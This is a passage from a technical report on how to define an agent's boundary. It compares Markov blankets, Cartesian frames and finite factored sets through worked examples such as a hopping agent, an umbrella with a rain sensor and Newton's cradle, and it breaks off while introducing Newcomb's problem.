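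### One boundary or several in practice

Some programs search for boundaries instead of having the modeller specify them. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* starts from unlabelled data because using labels such as "player 1's position" would already assume where the agents are. Zarncke's program tests clusters of variables for blankets that leak no more than ε, an amount the modeller chooses. If the tests fail, it tries again with fewer clusters.

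Each run produces one set of boundaries, but only because the program stops at the first set that passes. A looser ε would generally let it stop sooner, with more and smaller agents, and a stricter one would make it merge them. Zarncke proposes choosing the ε that best predicts the internal variables from the external ones. This would at least replace a free choice with a rule. The post doesn't compare the boundaries at different values of ε, and the program has run only on simulated agents. Zarncke also warns that overlooking a common cause could put boundaries in the wrong place. This is a particular concern for an agent built on a language model that runs on several computers and relies on human operators.

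Beck and Ramstead's blanket-detection algorithm, which searches for the labelling that best explains the data, allows two readings of Newton's cradle. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) extends the algorithm to product design and makes this ambiguity explicit. The extended algorithm penalises blankets that don't do what the designer wants, so it balances fit to the data against function. When several blankets fit the data, the designer's requirements determine which one is chosen, and a gradual change in those requirements can make the algorithm switch abruptly from one kind of boundary to another.

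Possati also shows that if the data carry no information, the requirements alone determine the boundary. This follows almost automatically from adding the two scores, so we learn little from it about real objects. The more useful result is a simulation in which the data carry a little information and the requirements still dominate. A designer can reasonably accept that, because a cup is supposed to serve a purpose, but a biologist who wants to know where an organism ends has no equivalent requirements to add.

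These programs therefore don't show that data single out one boundary. The method in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* returns one without checking for others, while Possati expects several and uses a purpose to choose among them. Causal tests have the same problem. Abel and colleagues quote an admission in *Discovering Agents* that finding an agent is relative to "a choice of variables that appear in our causal model".

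### What would settle the matter

The best evidence that a boundary is found in the world would be agreement between different methods that start from different variables. Researchers could record one system at several levels of detail, then look for its boundary using blanket detection, clustering and intervention. They would translate each result into the coarsest description to compare them. They would also need to vary the leak tolerance and the length of a time step, because agreement at only one setting would prove little.

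The methods would have to differ enough for their agreement to be informative. Two programs that both group variables by shared information would both merge Zarncke's solar panels, so their agreement would add almost no evidence. A control like Pearson's empty disks is just as important, because if every method also finds a boundary around an arbitrary patch, the agreement may reflect only that nearby things influence each other more than distant ones.

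The methods might also agree on a short list of boundaries instead of a single one. That would support the commentator who thinks agents have several real boundaries. If the list kept changing with each new choice of variables, instrumentalism would look much more plausible. The answer could easily differ from one system to another. Many methods would probably agree on roughly where a bacterium's boundary is, because its membrane matters to its chemistry, movement and survival, but they would probably disagree about the boundary of a person using a stick.

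## Agents that move and interfaces that change

A bacterium swims towards food, and a person picks up a stick and later puts it down. Both cases are difficult for a definition that fixes an agent's boundary once. In 2023 Abram Demski, who co-wrote "Embedded Agency", published an argument that Markov blankets can't handle even the bacterium. He credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat, whom Garrabrant thanks for help with Cartesian frames.

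### Why no fixed set of nodes contains the agent

Eisenstat's argument is about structural blankets, which are sets of nodes that cut a given causal graph in two. Suppose the graph describes physics, with one node for whatever is at each place at each moment. To draw a blanket around an agent, we have to choose which nodes are inside. This is easy if the agent stands still or follows a path we know in advance, because we can choose the nodes for where it will be at each moment.

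A bacterium turns left or right depending on which side it meets sugar, so the nodes on the left-hand path contain the bacterium in some histories and only water in others. If we include only one path, we sometimes miss the bacterium, and if we include both, we always include some water. No fixed set of nodes contains exactly the agent in every history. The same problem applies to almost everything people call an agent, because almost all agents change course in response to their surroundings.

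Watching which way the bacterium goes doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the probability distribution over all histories, before we know the value of any variable. Once we know every value, there is nothing left to learn, so every set of nodes trivially counts as a blanket.

Demski considers building a different graph, with one node for each moment of the agent's existence, wherever the agent is at that moment. We could easily draw a blanket around those nodes, but we would have to find the agent before we could build the graph, so the blanket wouldn't help us find it.

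A graph of places fails for organisms because they move, so another option is to let the nodes follow particles. This works for a thrown stone, which keeps the same atoms, but not for organisms, which take in new ones when they eat. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022), one of the commentaries on Bruineberg and colleagues, argues that living things, unlike machines, continually destroy and regenerate their boundaries and other components. It concludes that organisms do not have stable Markov blankets. Which molecules end up in a bacterium depends on what it encounters, so Eisenstat's argument applies again.

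Ramstead suggests that weak blankets, which leak slightly, may help with material turnover and with things like candle flames. They could help over short periods, when only a few molecules cross. But if the blanket is a fixed set of molecules, small leaks add up until none of the original molecules is left.

In 2017, Biehl had used gliders to reach a conclusion similar to Eisenstat's. Biehl also noted that the blankets in Friston's simulated fluid contain different particles at different times and in different runs. Friston can look for a blanket again at each moment, but this identifies only which particles belong together then, not which later collection of particles is the same thing.

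### Blankets made of derived variables

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied to Demski that a blanket can be any random variable that makes one part of the world independent of another, not only a set of nodes. A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on how things turn out. The temperature of the bacterium's surface is one, even though we would have to measure it in a different place in each history.

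Demski accepted this and added a note to the post withdrawing the general claim. The argument had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket must relate neatly to a causal model.

The following example, worked out for this report, shows how much the reply achieves. An agent carries a bit M, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A light L points left or right, also with equal probability, and the agent moves into the cell on that side. The table gives the contents of the left cell and then the right cell in each of the four possible worlds.

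| | Light points left | Light points right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent carries 0 | 0, empty | empty, 0 |
| Agent carries 1 | 1, empty | empty, 1 |

Suppose we separate the agent from its environment by calling one cell the inside and the other the outside. Each cell is empty half the time, contains 0 a quarter of the time and contains 1 a quarter of the time, so it has 1.5 bits of uncertainty. The four worlds are equally likely, so the two cells together have 2 bits of uncertainty. The cells therefore share 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit of information, which is the agent's location.

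If we add the light as a third variable, it screens off one cell from the other. But this still doesn't separate the agent from its environment, because each cell contains the agent in only half the worlds.

The shared information always equals the uncertainty about the light's direction. If the light pointed left 90% of the time, the cells would share 0.47 bits, and if it always pointed left, they would share none. As Eisenstat's argument implies, dividing up the cells works only when the agent's path is predictable.

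The cells don't factor the worlds either. Each cell has three possible contents, but only four of the nine combinations can occur. By contrast, each combination of M and L gives exactly one world, so the table above is a Cartesian frame and a strict factorization, with the agent as the rows and the environment as the columns.

A blanket account can draw the same boundary as the frame if we allow derived variables. We can define M as the number in whichever cell isn't empty, and L as the side that cell is on. Both are functions of the contents of the two cells. They share no information, so we can put M inside and L outside with nothing between them.

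They also agree that the agent's position is outside the agent. This is odd but reasonable here, because the light alone determines the position. However, it means the inside is no longer a piece of matter.

Biehl and Polani take the agent's position into account by letting a pattern occupy different cells in different histories. A pattern perceives a difference in its surroundings if that difference changes the probabilities of its possible futures, including futures in other cells. The hopping agent therefore perceives the light. But its hop isn't an action in their sense, because the same surroundings always lead to the same hop.

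If the agent chose its direction using M instead, the hop would be an "extent action", which changes which cells the pattern occupies. A "value action" changes only the contents of those cells. Standard models with a fixed interface have only value actions. Biehl and Polani point out that information-theoretic measures are easy to write down for value actions, but nobody had yet done so for extent actions. They leave open whether agents that can take both kinds of action are more capable.

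### What Wentworth's reply leaves open

Wentworth still saw a difficulty with the reply, since we presumably can't know which variable is the blanket without knowing where the agent will be. Demski disagreed, because we can know that the temperature and lighting at the skin make up a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

The example of the hopping agent supports Demski's view. Someone can understand "the number in whichever cell isn't empty" without knowing which cell that is, but they need to know to look for a non-empty cell. This is obvious in a world of two cells. In a molecule-by-molecule description of a pond, it would be very hard to define "the bacterium's surface", and Wentworth doesn't explain how in his reply.

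According to Demski, Eisenstat was fairly satisfied with the reply but thought it raised further questions. One is how to recover the direction of causation when the blanket is an arbitrary random variable, which has no arrows. Critch's definition depends on distinguishing the parts of a blanket that carry influence inward from those that carry it outward, and in a causal graph the arrows show which are which.

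In the two-cell world, let left be 0 and right be 1, and let "match" be whether the agent's number agrees with the light. The number and the match are independent, so based on the statistics alone, we could also put the number inside the boundary and the match outside. An experiment could give us a reason to put the light outside instead, because if we overwrite the agent's number after it has hopped, the match changes but the light doesn't. But to run this experiment, we have to know how to change the number without disturbing anything else, and defining a blanket as any random variable doesn't provide that causal knowledge.

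Another participant suggested allowing only derived variables that fit into a higher-level causal model. Setting a variable in that model would have to correspond consistently to some change in the underlying physics. This would restore the causal arrows wherever such a model exists, but nobody in the exchange showed that one exists for a moving agent's surface.

### A program that finds moving boundaries

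Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead designed the algorithm in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* to find the variables itself. It starts with measurements of many small elements over time, such as the temperature at each point along a fuse. It assumes that three groups of hidden variables summarize all of these, with s for the environment, b for the boundary and z for the object. In the version they tested, the hidden variables change according to

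(s, b, z) at t + 1 = A × (s, b, z) at t + a constant + noise

where A is a table of numbers with zeros wherever s would act directly on z or z on s. The environment and the object can therefore influence each other only through the boundary.

Each element also has a label at each moment, which assigns it to the environment, the boundary or the object. Its measurements depend only on the hidden variables for that label. An element's label can change over time, but not directly between environment and object. A molecule of food, for example, has to be part of the boundary before it can be part of the cell. This rule presumably requires frequent measurements, since something that crossed a thin membrane between two measurements would appear to skip the boundary.

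The algorithm deals with Eisenstat's argument in much the way Wentworth suggested. The independence condition applies to the hidden variables rather than to a fixed set of elements. The labels depend on what happens in each run, so the object can be on the left in one run and on the right in another. The algorithm only partly answers the question of causal direction, because the equation runs forward in time but doesn't divide the boundary into sensory and active parts.

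To fit the model, the program estimates the labels from the hidden variables, then the hidden variables from the labels. It repeats these two steps, then updates A and the other parameters. Letting labels change makes the number of possible blankets enormous, so Beck and Ramstead add a preference for simple dynamics. The program scores each solution by a Bayesian measure that rewards fit to the data and penalizes complexity, which favours labels that let a few hidden variables describe the whole system. Beck and Ramstead ran the program at least ten times on each system and reported the best-scoring solution.

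Beck and Ramstead think a label is good if it helps with prediction and makes the data easier to summarize, and they don't claim that the labelled objects have any special metaphysical status. They say the program can't be relied on for prediction, which is particularly awkward given this standard. The program's linear equations treat any nonlinear behaviour as noise. In the full theory, the boundary variables also affect how labels change, but the tested version leaves this out. Without new data, its labels soon drift towards a state in which they no longer depend on what the system is doing.

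### What the program found

Beck and Ramstead tested the program on four simulated systems. The simplest was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings in at one end knocks a ball out at the other. An older method, which uses the forces between the balls to look for a fixed blanket, found an object centred on the middle ball regardless of how the cradle was moving.

The new program most often labelled the moving balls as the object, whichever side they were on, and the nearly stationary balls as the environment. In this solution, the object was made of different balls each time it changed sides. A ball belonged to the boundary only briefly, around a collision, so most of the time the boundary contained no balls.

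In another common solution, the stationary balls were the boundary. A ball swinging on one side was the object, and a ball swinging on the other was the environment, so the object had no balls whenever the motion was on the environment's side. Beck and Ramstead say that both solutions match how people see the cradle, as a single pendulum or as two interacting groups of balls. That seems right, but the solutions differ on whether the thing swinging on the left is the same thing that was just swinging on the right.

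The burning fuse is a more important test because Friston wrote in 2013 that a candle flame can't have a Markov blanket. He argued that moving gas almost immediately destroys any pattern of interactions among the flame's molecules. Beck and Ramstead simulated 200 flames travelling along a fuse, with varying supplies of fuel and oxygen, and recorded each flame at 200 places and 800 moments. The best solution labelled the burning zone as the object, its front and back edges as the boundary, and the burned and unburned parts of the fuse as the environment. When one flame went out partway through, the object label disappeared too, which is useful evidence that the program doesn't always find an object.

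In the same solution, the object's hidden variable tracked how much heat the flame released, while the environment's tracked where the flame was. As with the hopping agent, the object's position was treated as part of the environment.

Some runs gave less sensible solutions, such as labelling the burned stretch behind the flame as the object and the heat-releasing zone as the boundary. These solutions scored lower, which is good evidence that a preference for simplicity helps, at least for fuses.

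The third system was the Lorenz attractor, in which a single point circles one of two regions and switches between them at irregular intervals. The program labelled the point as object when it was near the left-hand region, as environment when it was near the right-hand one, and as boundary while it was crossing over. Beck and Ramstead suggest that this could represent one object changing its identity. This labelling could be a good way to detect such changes, but it has little to do with separating an agent from its surroundings, because the system has only one element and so nothing is outside the object while the object exists.

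The last system was Particle Lenia, an artificial-life simulation in which particles attract or repel one another depending on distance. A random soup of particles formed a cell-like cluster with a nucleus and a membrane. Later the membrane grew rotating arms and the nucleus became more compact. Beck and Ramstead allowed the program up to eleven objects, and it used five: the disordered soup, the simple membrane, the membrane with arms, the loose nucleus and the compact nucleus. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing labels as they moved, so the program allows matter to pass from one object to another.

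But when the membrane grew arms, the program gave it a new object label. Beck and Ramstead classify objects by how their boundaries behave, so a large change in behaviour can make one membrane count as two objects. This helps detect that an interface has changed, but not track the same thing through the change.

The flame is a good answer to the objection that a thing with a blanket must keep the same parts. It is a weaker answer to *Boundaries and borders gone!*, which says that a model of an organism must capture the conditions the organism needs to exist. The program finds where the boundary is at each moment but doesn't identify what keeps rebuilding it. Also, none of the four systems tested contains an agent that steers according to what it senses, which is the case that started the argument.

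### Do two blankets overlap in a blanket?

Beck and Ramstead also state that the intersection of any two blankets is a blanket, and they use this to explain how a blanket can consist of separate pieces. Demski's counterexample to a similar claim shows that the intersection of two blankets is not always a blanket.

A three-by-three grid has nodes a, b and c in the top row, d, e and f in the middle, and g, h and i at the bottom. Each node has arrows to any neighbour on its right and any neighbour below. The blanket of node a consists of its children, b and d. The blanket of node c consists of its parent b, its child f, and f's other parent, e. Only b is in both blankets.

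The node b is not a blanket, because a blanket would divide the other eight nodes into two groups that are independent once we know b. With b removed, arrows followed forwards or backwards still connect all eight nodes, so every division cuts at least one direct influence. Knowing b does make a and c independent of each other, but each is still connected to the other nodes.

The problem is even clearer in a larger grid, where the blankets of two distant nodes don't overlap. The empty set would then have to count as a blanket between connected parts of the grid.

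The claim is true for two blankets around the *same* variable, provided that every combination of values is possible. To surround a and c together, we need the union of their blankets, b, d, e and f, which separates the pair from the bottom row. A blanket can therefore surround an inside made of separate pieces, as Beck and Ramstead wanted. Their program doesn't use the false claim, so its results are unaffected.

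### Redrawing a frame

Frames avoid Eisenstat's problem because they don't locate the agent. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* says it does not assume that the agent is an object that persists over time. It doesn't matter where the agent goes while following one of its options.

A single frame still can't represent an agent that gains a tool or gives up a choice. For this we need a second frame and a way to get from one to the other. Garrabrant and colleagues define four operations that do this:

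| Operation | Effect on the frame | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Committing | Removes some of the agent's options | A driver rules out the country road |
| Assuming | Removes some of the environment's options | The agent assumes there will be no meteor |
| Externalizing | Moves part of the agent's choice to the environment | One member of a team treats the others as surroundings |
| Internalizing | Moves part of the environment's choice to the agent | The team takes on another member |

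Committing deletes rows and assuming deletes columns. To externalize, we first sort the agent's options into groups, such as those in which it takes an umbrella and those in which it doesn't. The new environment chooses a group b as well as e. The new agent chooses a function q that picks one option from each group in advance. The resulting world is q(b) · e. Internalizing does the same thing with the agent and the environment exchanged.

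Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, ignoring duplicate rows and columns, we can get from any agent to any of its subagents by committing and then externalizing. They treat an agent that has made a commitment as a subagent of its earlier self, so the same mathematics applies to a department within a company and a person who has made a promise.

Internalizing a variable and then externalizing it may not restore the original agent. For the agent that chooses an umbrella without seeing the weather, internalizing the weather gives it four options, one for each combination of weather and umbrella, and leaves the environment with only one. Externalizing the weather again produces an agent that selects an umbrella option for rain and one for dry weather, which gives it four policies. This is the frame of the agent that can see the weather, so the two operations together have given the original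 agent a perfect weather sensor.

An agent can always respond to a choice that it has externalized. This makes sense for a choice the agent made earlier and remembers, but less sense for a tool that someone has put down, because they may not know what happens to it afterwards. To describe the case of the tool, we would also have to remove the options that depend on information they don't have.

### How time enters a frame

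Garrabrant's *Time in Cartesian Frames* (2020) uses externalizing to represent an agent that acts more than once. In its example, Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit binary number together. Yosef chooses the first digit, Zoe chooses the second after seeing it, and Yosef then chooses the third.

In Yosef's frame, he has two choices for the first digit and four ways to choose the third, which can be 0, 1, the same as Zoe's digit or the opposite of it, so the frame has eight rows. It has four columns, because Zoe's digit can depend on Yosef's first digit in the same four ways. Yosef can observe only trivial facts in this frame. An observable fact must be one that *all* his choices can depend on, and he sees Zoe's digit before he chooses his last digit but after he has chosen his first.

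Now suppose Yosef has written the first digit. We externalize that choice, making it part of the environment. After we remove duplicates, the frame has four columns, one for each possible pair of opening digits, and sixteen rows, one for each way the third digit can depend on that pair. Yosef can no longer control the first digit, but he can observe both of the first two. He also has more options than before, because many policies that make the last digit depend on the first were identical when he chose the first digit himself.

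To represent time more generally, Garrabrant divides complete histories into groups that agree up to a given moment, with later moments giving finer divisions. Externalizing each division gives a series of agents, one for each moment, covering everything the agent does from then on. Garrabrant proves that, along the series, an agent never loses an observable fact and never gains a controllable one. As time passes, the agent can respond to more of what has happened but has less control.

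This result depends on the agent remembering its own choices. Suppose an agent sees the weather but forgets it before choosing whether to take an umbrella. Its options shrink from four policies to "always take it" and "always leave it", and rain stops being observable. We can represent this change by committing, but the theorem covers only a series made by externalizing, so it describes an agent with perfect memory, which real agents don't have.

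The construction also doesn't fully derive time from the frame, because someone has to supply the series of moments before there is anything to externalize. Garrabrant suggests avoiding this by looking for every pair of divisions of the histories such that some subagent could choose the facts in one while observing the facts in the other. The most detailed of these pairs would form a frontier that Garrabrant thinks looks a lot like time. Garrabrant left this for future work, along with combining frames with uncertainty about logic and mathematics.

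### When to redraw the boundary

Frames have no rule for when to use any of the four operations. When a person picks up a stick, we could internalize the stick's movements, or leave the stick in the environment and say that the person can now control where it goes. Both frames are valid, and neither contains information about whether the person has picked up the stick, so the modeller has to notice the change and choose how to respond.

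In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Clark argues that an agent is a process that keeps rebuilding its own boundary, and that a single agent can therefore have different boundaries at different times. He is replying to Hohwy, who identifies an agent with what lies inside its Markov blanket and had objected that counting a notebook as part of the mind would produce two overlapping agents with different boundaries. Clark gives the example of someone who uses a cane. They receive information through the cane, but when they lose it, it becomes another thing to look for.

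Clark's main example is metamorphosis. A caterpillar crawls and eats leaves, while the butterfly it becomes flies, drinks nectar and mates. No blanket lasts through the insect's whole life, but nobody thinks the caterpillar dies when it becomes a butterfly. Clark argues that we should identify the insect with its whole life cycle.

This is convincing for caterpillars because biology explains how the stages are connected. Genes control the change, and if researchers block them, the caterpillar never becomes a pupa. The idea is harder to apply to a person with a notebook. Clark says that people gradually incorporate tools they use often and integrate deeply into their thinking, but frequency and depth come in degrees, so there is no definite point at which the notebook becomes part of the person.

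Beck and Ramstead's program could help with part of the problem, since it can detect that an interface has started to behave differently. But when a membrane grew arms, the program treated it as a new object. It would probably do the same when a caterpillar became a butterfly, so someone would still have to specify that the two were the same insect.

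## Deterministic dependencies

Wentworth's reply to Eisenstat made Markov blankets work for moving agents by letting the blanket be a derived variable, such as the temperature of a bacterium's surface. But a derived variable is an exact function of the underlying physics, so a model that contains both has a deterministic dependency. Exact dependencies also appear whenever a modeller leaves out small errors. In the interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (Filan, 2021), Garrabrant gives the example of two calculators, where one determines what the other displays in a high-level model, though not quite in the physical world.

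Deterministic dependencies cause problems for the screening-off condition that defines a Markov blanket. Cartesian frames handle most of these dependencies easily, but they also run into a problem when something predicts the agent perfectly.

### When every copy is exact

In the umbrella example, the sensor is the blanket between the memory and the rain. The decision shouldn't be able to replace it, because the decision comes after the memory and carries nothing from the rain to the memory. To check this, we can work out how much information the memory and the rain still share once we know the decision. Since the rain affects the decision only through the memory, the amount is

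I(R ; V | A) = I(R ; V) − I(R ; A)

With the usual 10% copying errors, this is 0.32 − 0.20, or about 0.12 bits. Better copying shrinks it:

| Error rate of each copy | Bits that leak past the sensor | Bits that leak past the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.009 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

With no errors, the rain shares one bit with the memory and one with the decision, so the difference is zero. The sensor and the decision then serve equally well as the blanket, and no amount of data on the four variables would show whether the sensor or the decision lies between the rain and the memory.

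The problem also occurs when errors are rare but still present. At an error rate of 0.1%, the right boundary differs from the wrong one by less than a hundredth of a bit, and a researcher would need a lot of data to detect the difference. This is a problem for a theory of agents because the more reliable an agent's parts are, the harder it is to find its boundary from statistics.

With 10% errors, only ten of the 50 ways to divide up the four variables pass the test for a blanket. With perfect copies, 36 pass, which is every division with at least one variable in the blanket. If we also know that it is raining, we know every value, so all 50 pass trivially, including the 14 with an empty blanket. The same would happen in the Game of Life if we knew the starting grid. So to look for blankets in a deterministic world, we have to be uncertain about how it started.

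### Why the smallest blanket stops being unique

The general explanation is a rule called the intersection property. For three variables T, X and Y, it says:

- if T is independent of X given Y,
- and T is independent of Y given X,
- then T is independent of X and Y together.

This fails for the perfect umbrella, although it sounds like common sense. Let T be the rain, X the sensor and Y the decision. T is independent of X given Y, and of Y given X, but it is not independent of X and Y together, because either one reveals the rain.

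Pearl proved in 1988 that a variable has only one smallest blanket if the intersection property holds, as *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (2015) recounts. Suppose a variable had two different smallest blankets. Given the first, the variable is independent of whatever is only in the second, and vice versa. By the intersection property, it is then independent of both leftover parts given just the variables that the two blankets share. The shared variables would therefore form a smaller blanket, contradicting the assumption that the original two were smallest.

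*On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (Boege, 2025) surveys when the property holds. The best-known sufficient condition is that every combination of values has a positive probability. Copies with 10% errors meet this condition, because all sixteen umbrella worlds are possible. If the copies are perfect, only two worlds are possible and the condition is not met. Boege shows that the property always fails when a non-constant variable is an exact function of X and also of Y, as the rain is with perfect copies.

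However, some impossible combinations are harmless. Suppose a graph has a dot for each value of X and each value of Y, with a line between two dots if those values can occur together. If the graph is connected, the property holds for X and Y whatever T is. For example, if the agent never takes the umbrella unless the sensor reads rain, but sometimes forgets it, one of the four combinations of sensor and decision is impossible. The other three still connect all the dots, so the decision can't substitute for the sensor. If the decision copies the sensor perfectly, the graph splits into two separate pieces, one for rain and one for dry.

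Boege also recounts a theorem that if X and Y can each do the screening-off, then the information about which piece of the drawing we are in, which X and Y each determine exactly, can do it alone. For the perfect umbrella, this information is a single bit that the sensor and the decision both carry. Garrabrant would presumably welcome this result, since he told Filan that there is nothing real about variables beyond their information content, so it makes no sense to ask which of two identical copies a third variable is "looking at". That view is reasonable for a probability distribution but less convincing for an actual umbrella, because putting tape over the sensor will change what the agent remembers and hiding the umbrella won't.

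Statisticians often make assumptions that rule this problem out. *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines "the" Markov blanket of a variable as the minimal set that screens it off from the rest, and assumes faithfulness, meaning that the data contain no independences beyond those the causal graph implies. The perfect umbrella example violates faithfulness, because its graph doesn't imply that the decision separates the memory from the rain. The assumption is standard and often sensible, but it can fail badly. *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (2023) studies a geometric version of independence for embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model, and reports that the intersection property rarely holds for them. Without that property, a variable can still have a unique smallest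 blanket, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Restoring a blanket with noise or experiments

One repair is to add a little noise, which makes every combination possible again. Friston's equations of motion include noise in every variable, so they mostly avoid the problem. But the answer can depend on where the noise is added. Wang and Wang (2017), in *On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects*, prove that if a variable has several smallest blankets, adding independent noise to every variable outside a chosen one makes it the only smallest blanket, however weak the noise.

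Suppose all the umbrella's copies are perfect, but the instrument that records the sensor is wrong 1% of the time. The memory and the rain still share 0.08 bits given the recorded reading, but none given the decision, so an analyst would conclude that the decision is the boundary. If the errors were in recording the decision instead, the analyst would correctly choose the sensor.

Wang and Wang use this to show that we can't always measure how strongly X influences Y from data alone. They want a measure that

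- depends only on the joint distribution;
- is zero if Y has a unique smallest blanket and X isn't in it;
- is at least a certain positive amount if Y has a unique smallest blanket and X is in it;
- changes only slightly when the probabilities change slightly.

If X is in some of Y's smallest Markov blankets but not all of them, no measure can meet all four requirements. A tiny amount of noise in one place would require the measure's value to be zero, and a tiny amount elsewhere would require it to be clearly positive. The paper mentions breast cancer research as a practical case, where several different sets of genes predict survival almost equally well.

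They also offer a test for whether there is more than one smallest blanket. It finds one, removes its members one at a time, and checks whether the remaining variables contain a substitute. In simulations with ten candidate variables, the test worked well given enough data. It can't identify the right boundary when there are several, but a researcher can use it to learn when not to trust the one a program returned.

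Experiments can identify the channel when undisturbed data can't, at least for physical copies. On a wet day, we can hold the perfect sensor at "dry" and see that the memory records "dry". If we instead force the agent to leave the umbrella at home, the memory still records rain, so the channel is the sensor. *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* makes a similar point about electric circuits. An exact law relates the current through a resistor to the voltage across it, but if the power supply fixes the current, the current causes the voltage. We can test this by swapping the resistor and seeing which of the two changes. The direction of causation depends on the supply, so the model has to include it.

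No experiment can change a function of a variable while holding the variable fixed. For example, we can't change the average temperature of a house while keeping every room's temperature the same, although we can tape over a sensor without touching the memory. Likewise, we can't change the temperature of a bacterium's surface without changing the state of its molecules.

### An average and its parts

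Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, use an average to show that causal graphs can't represent such relationships properly. To make their example concrete, let X be the list of temperatures in every room of a house, Y their average, and Z a slightly noisy reading of the average. Then:

- once we know the average, the separate temperatures tell us nothing more about the reading;
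- once we know the separate temperatures, the average tells us nothing more about the reading, because we can calculate it;
- the reading still depends on the temperatures and the average together.

These three facts violate the intersection property. But d-separation, the rule for reading independences off a causal graph, always satisfies that property, so no causal graph can have exactly the right independences. The natural graph, with arrows from the temperatures to the average and from the average to the reading, implies the first fact but not the second.

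### Factored spaces

Garrabrant (2021) observes in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* that Pearl's methods start with a list of variables that somebody has already chosen. One could instead start with a set of possible worlds and consider every variable definable on it, but many of these variables are exact functions of each other. According to Garrabrant, Pearl's methods can't infer the time order of such variables without experimental data. Garrabrant had been working on this problem since finishing Cartesian frames, and the theory of finite factored sets was meant to solve it. Factored space models are a more recent version of that theory.

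A factored space is a finite set of worlds written as a product of factors,

Ω = Ω₁ × Ω₂ × … × Ωₙ

where we can think of each factor as a separate source of randomness. A probability distribution factorizes over the space if the factors are independent. A variable is any function of the world, and one variable is derived from another if the second always determines the first. The average therefore has the same status as the temperatures.

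The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. For the umbrella, we can use four factors, one for the rain and one for whether each copy goes wrong:

| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| Rain | Rain |
| Sensor | Rain, sensor error |
| Memory | Rain, sensor error, memory error |
| Decision | Rain, sensor error, memory error, decision error |

One variable comes before another if its history is a subset of the other's, so the histories give the right order for the four variables without any arrows.

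Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. This distinguishes real independence from coincidence. Whether the umbrella matches the weather depends only on the three errors, so the match is structurally independent of the rain. The match is statistically independent of the decision only because it rains on exactly half of all days. They aren't structurally independent, because both their histories include the three errors.

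Learning something can change a history. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two coins, each of which is a factor. Normally, the history of the first coin's result is just the first coin. If we learn that both coins landed the same way, only two outcomes remain, both heads and both tails. The first coin's result can then no longer vary separately from the second's, so its history contains both coins.

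In general, let C be the set of worlds that remain possible. For a set J of factors to generate a variable X given C, two things must be true:

- within C, the factors in J determine X;
- C = C_J × C_rest, meaning that any values J can still take may occur with any values the other factors can still take.

The history of X given C is the smallest such J. In the coin example, the first coin alone satisfies the first condition but not the second, because the product would also include the two outcomes in which the coins differ. X and Y are structurally independent given Z if, for every value of Z, their histories given that value share no factor.

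Garrabrant and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that X and Y are structurally independent given Z if and only if they are statistically independent given Z in *every* distribution that factorizes over the space. Checking all the distributions in some small region is enough, because independence can be written as polynomial equations in the probabilities, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere.

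Structural independence is stricter than statistical independence. Suppose an agent encrypts its memory with a random key and publishes the result. Without the key, the published text contains no information about the memory, so the two are statistically independent. But the text's history includes everything in the memory's history, so they are structurally dependent. Which kind of independence is more useful for defining the agent's boundary depends on whether anyone outside might have the key.

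### What the factors decide

In the umbrella example, given the sensor's reading, the history of the rain contains the rain and the sensor error, while the history of the memory contains only the memory error. These histories don't overlap, so the sensor is a blanket. Given the decision, all four factors constrain one another, and the histories of the rain and the memory each contain all four, so the decision isn't a blanket.

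This remains true even if every error has probability zero, because structural independence has to hold for every distribution over the factors. A factored space can therefore identify the sensor as the boundary of a perfect umbrella, as long as it includes errors that never happen. If we leave those errors out, the rain is the only factor and the other variables are copies of it. The space then correctly represents the sensor and the decision as equally good blankets once again, but it gives no basis for choosing between them.

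So the theory depends heavily on somebody supplying the right factors. By Garrabrant's count, a set of sixteen worlds, like the one in the umbrella example, can be factorized in 181,880,899,201 ways. One of these treats the whole set as a single factor and is compatible with any distribution. Data can rule out many of the others, but as we saw with noise, the choice of where errors could occur can determine which variable is the boundary.

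Factored sets also can't express the direction of entanglement, as Garrabrant conceded in a comment on *Boundaries vs Frames*. Overlap between histories is symmetric, so a leak into the agent looks the same as a leak out of it. The order of histories gives some direction in a simple chain like the umbrella example. It gives less when an agent and its environment keep affecting each other, because each one's history soon includes some past randomness from both, and neither history contains the other.

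The theory also covers only finite spaces. Garrabrant gave Filan one reason, using the example of an infinite sequence of ones and zeros. We can tell whether the sequence has finitely many ones by looking at everything after the tenth digit, the thousandth, or any other. Because there is no smallest set of digits that we need to look at, the question of whether there are finitely many ones has no history.

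### Frames and perfect predictors

Exact dependencies cause no problems for most frames. The rule that gives the world for each pair of options is an exact function, and a constraint such as "the memory always equals the sensor" only reduces the number of possible worlds. Frames work better without noise, because an agent needs a perfect sensor to observe rain.

The difficulty comes when the constraint connects the agent's choice to its environment. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. In their paper on Cartesian frames, Garrabrant and colleagues use this problem to introduce the idea of a matrix, with the contents of the opaque box as the environment:

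| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

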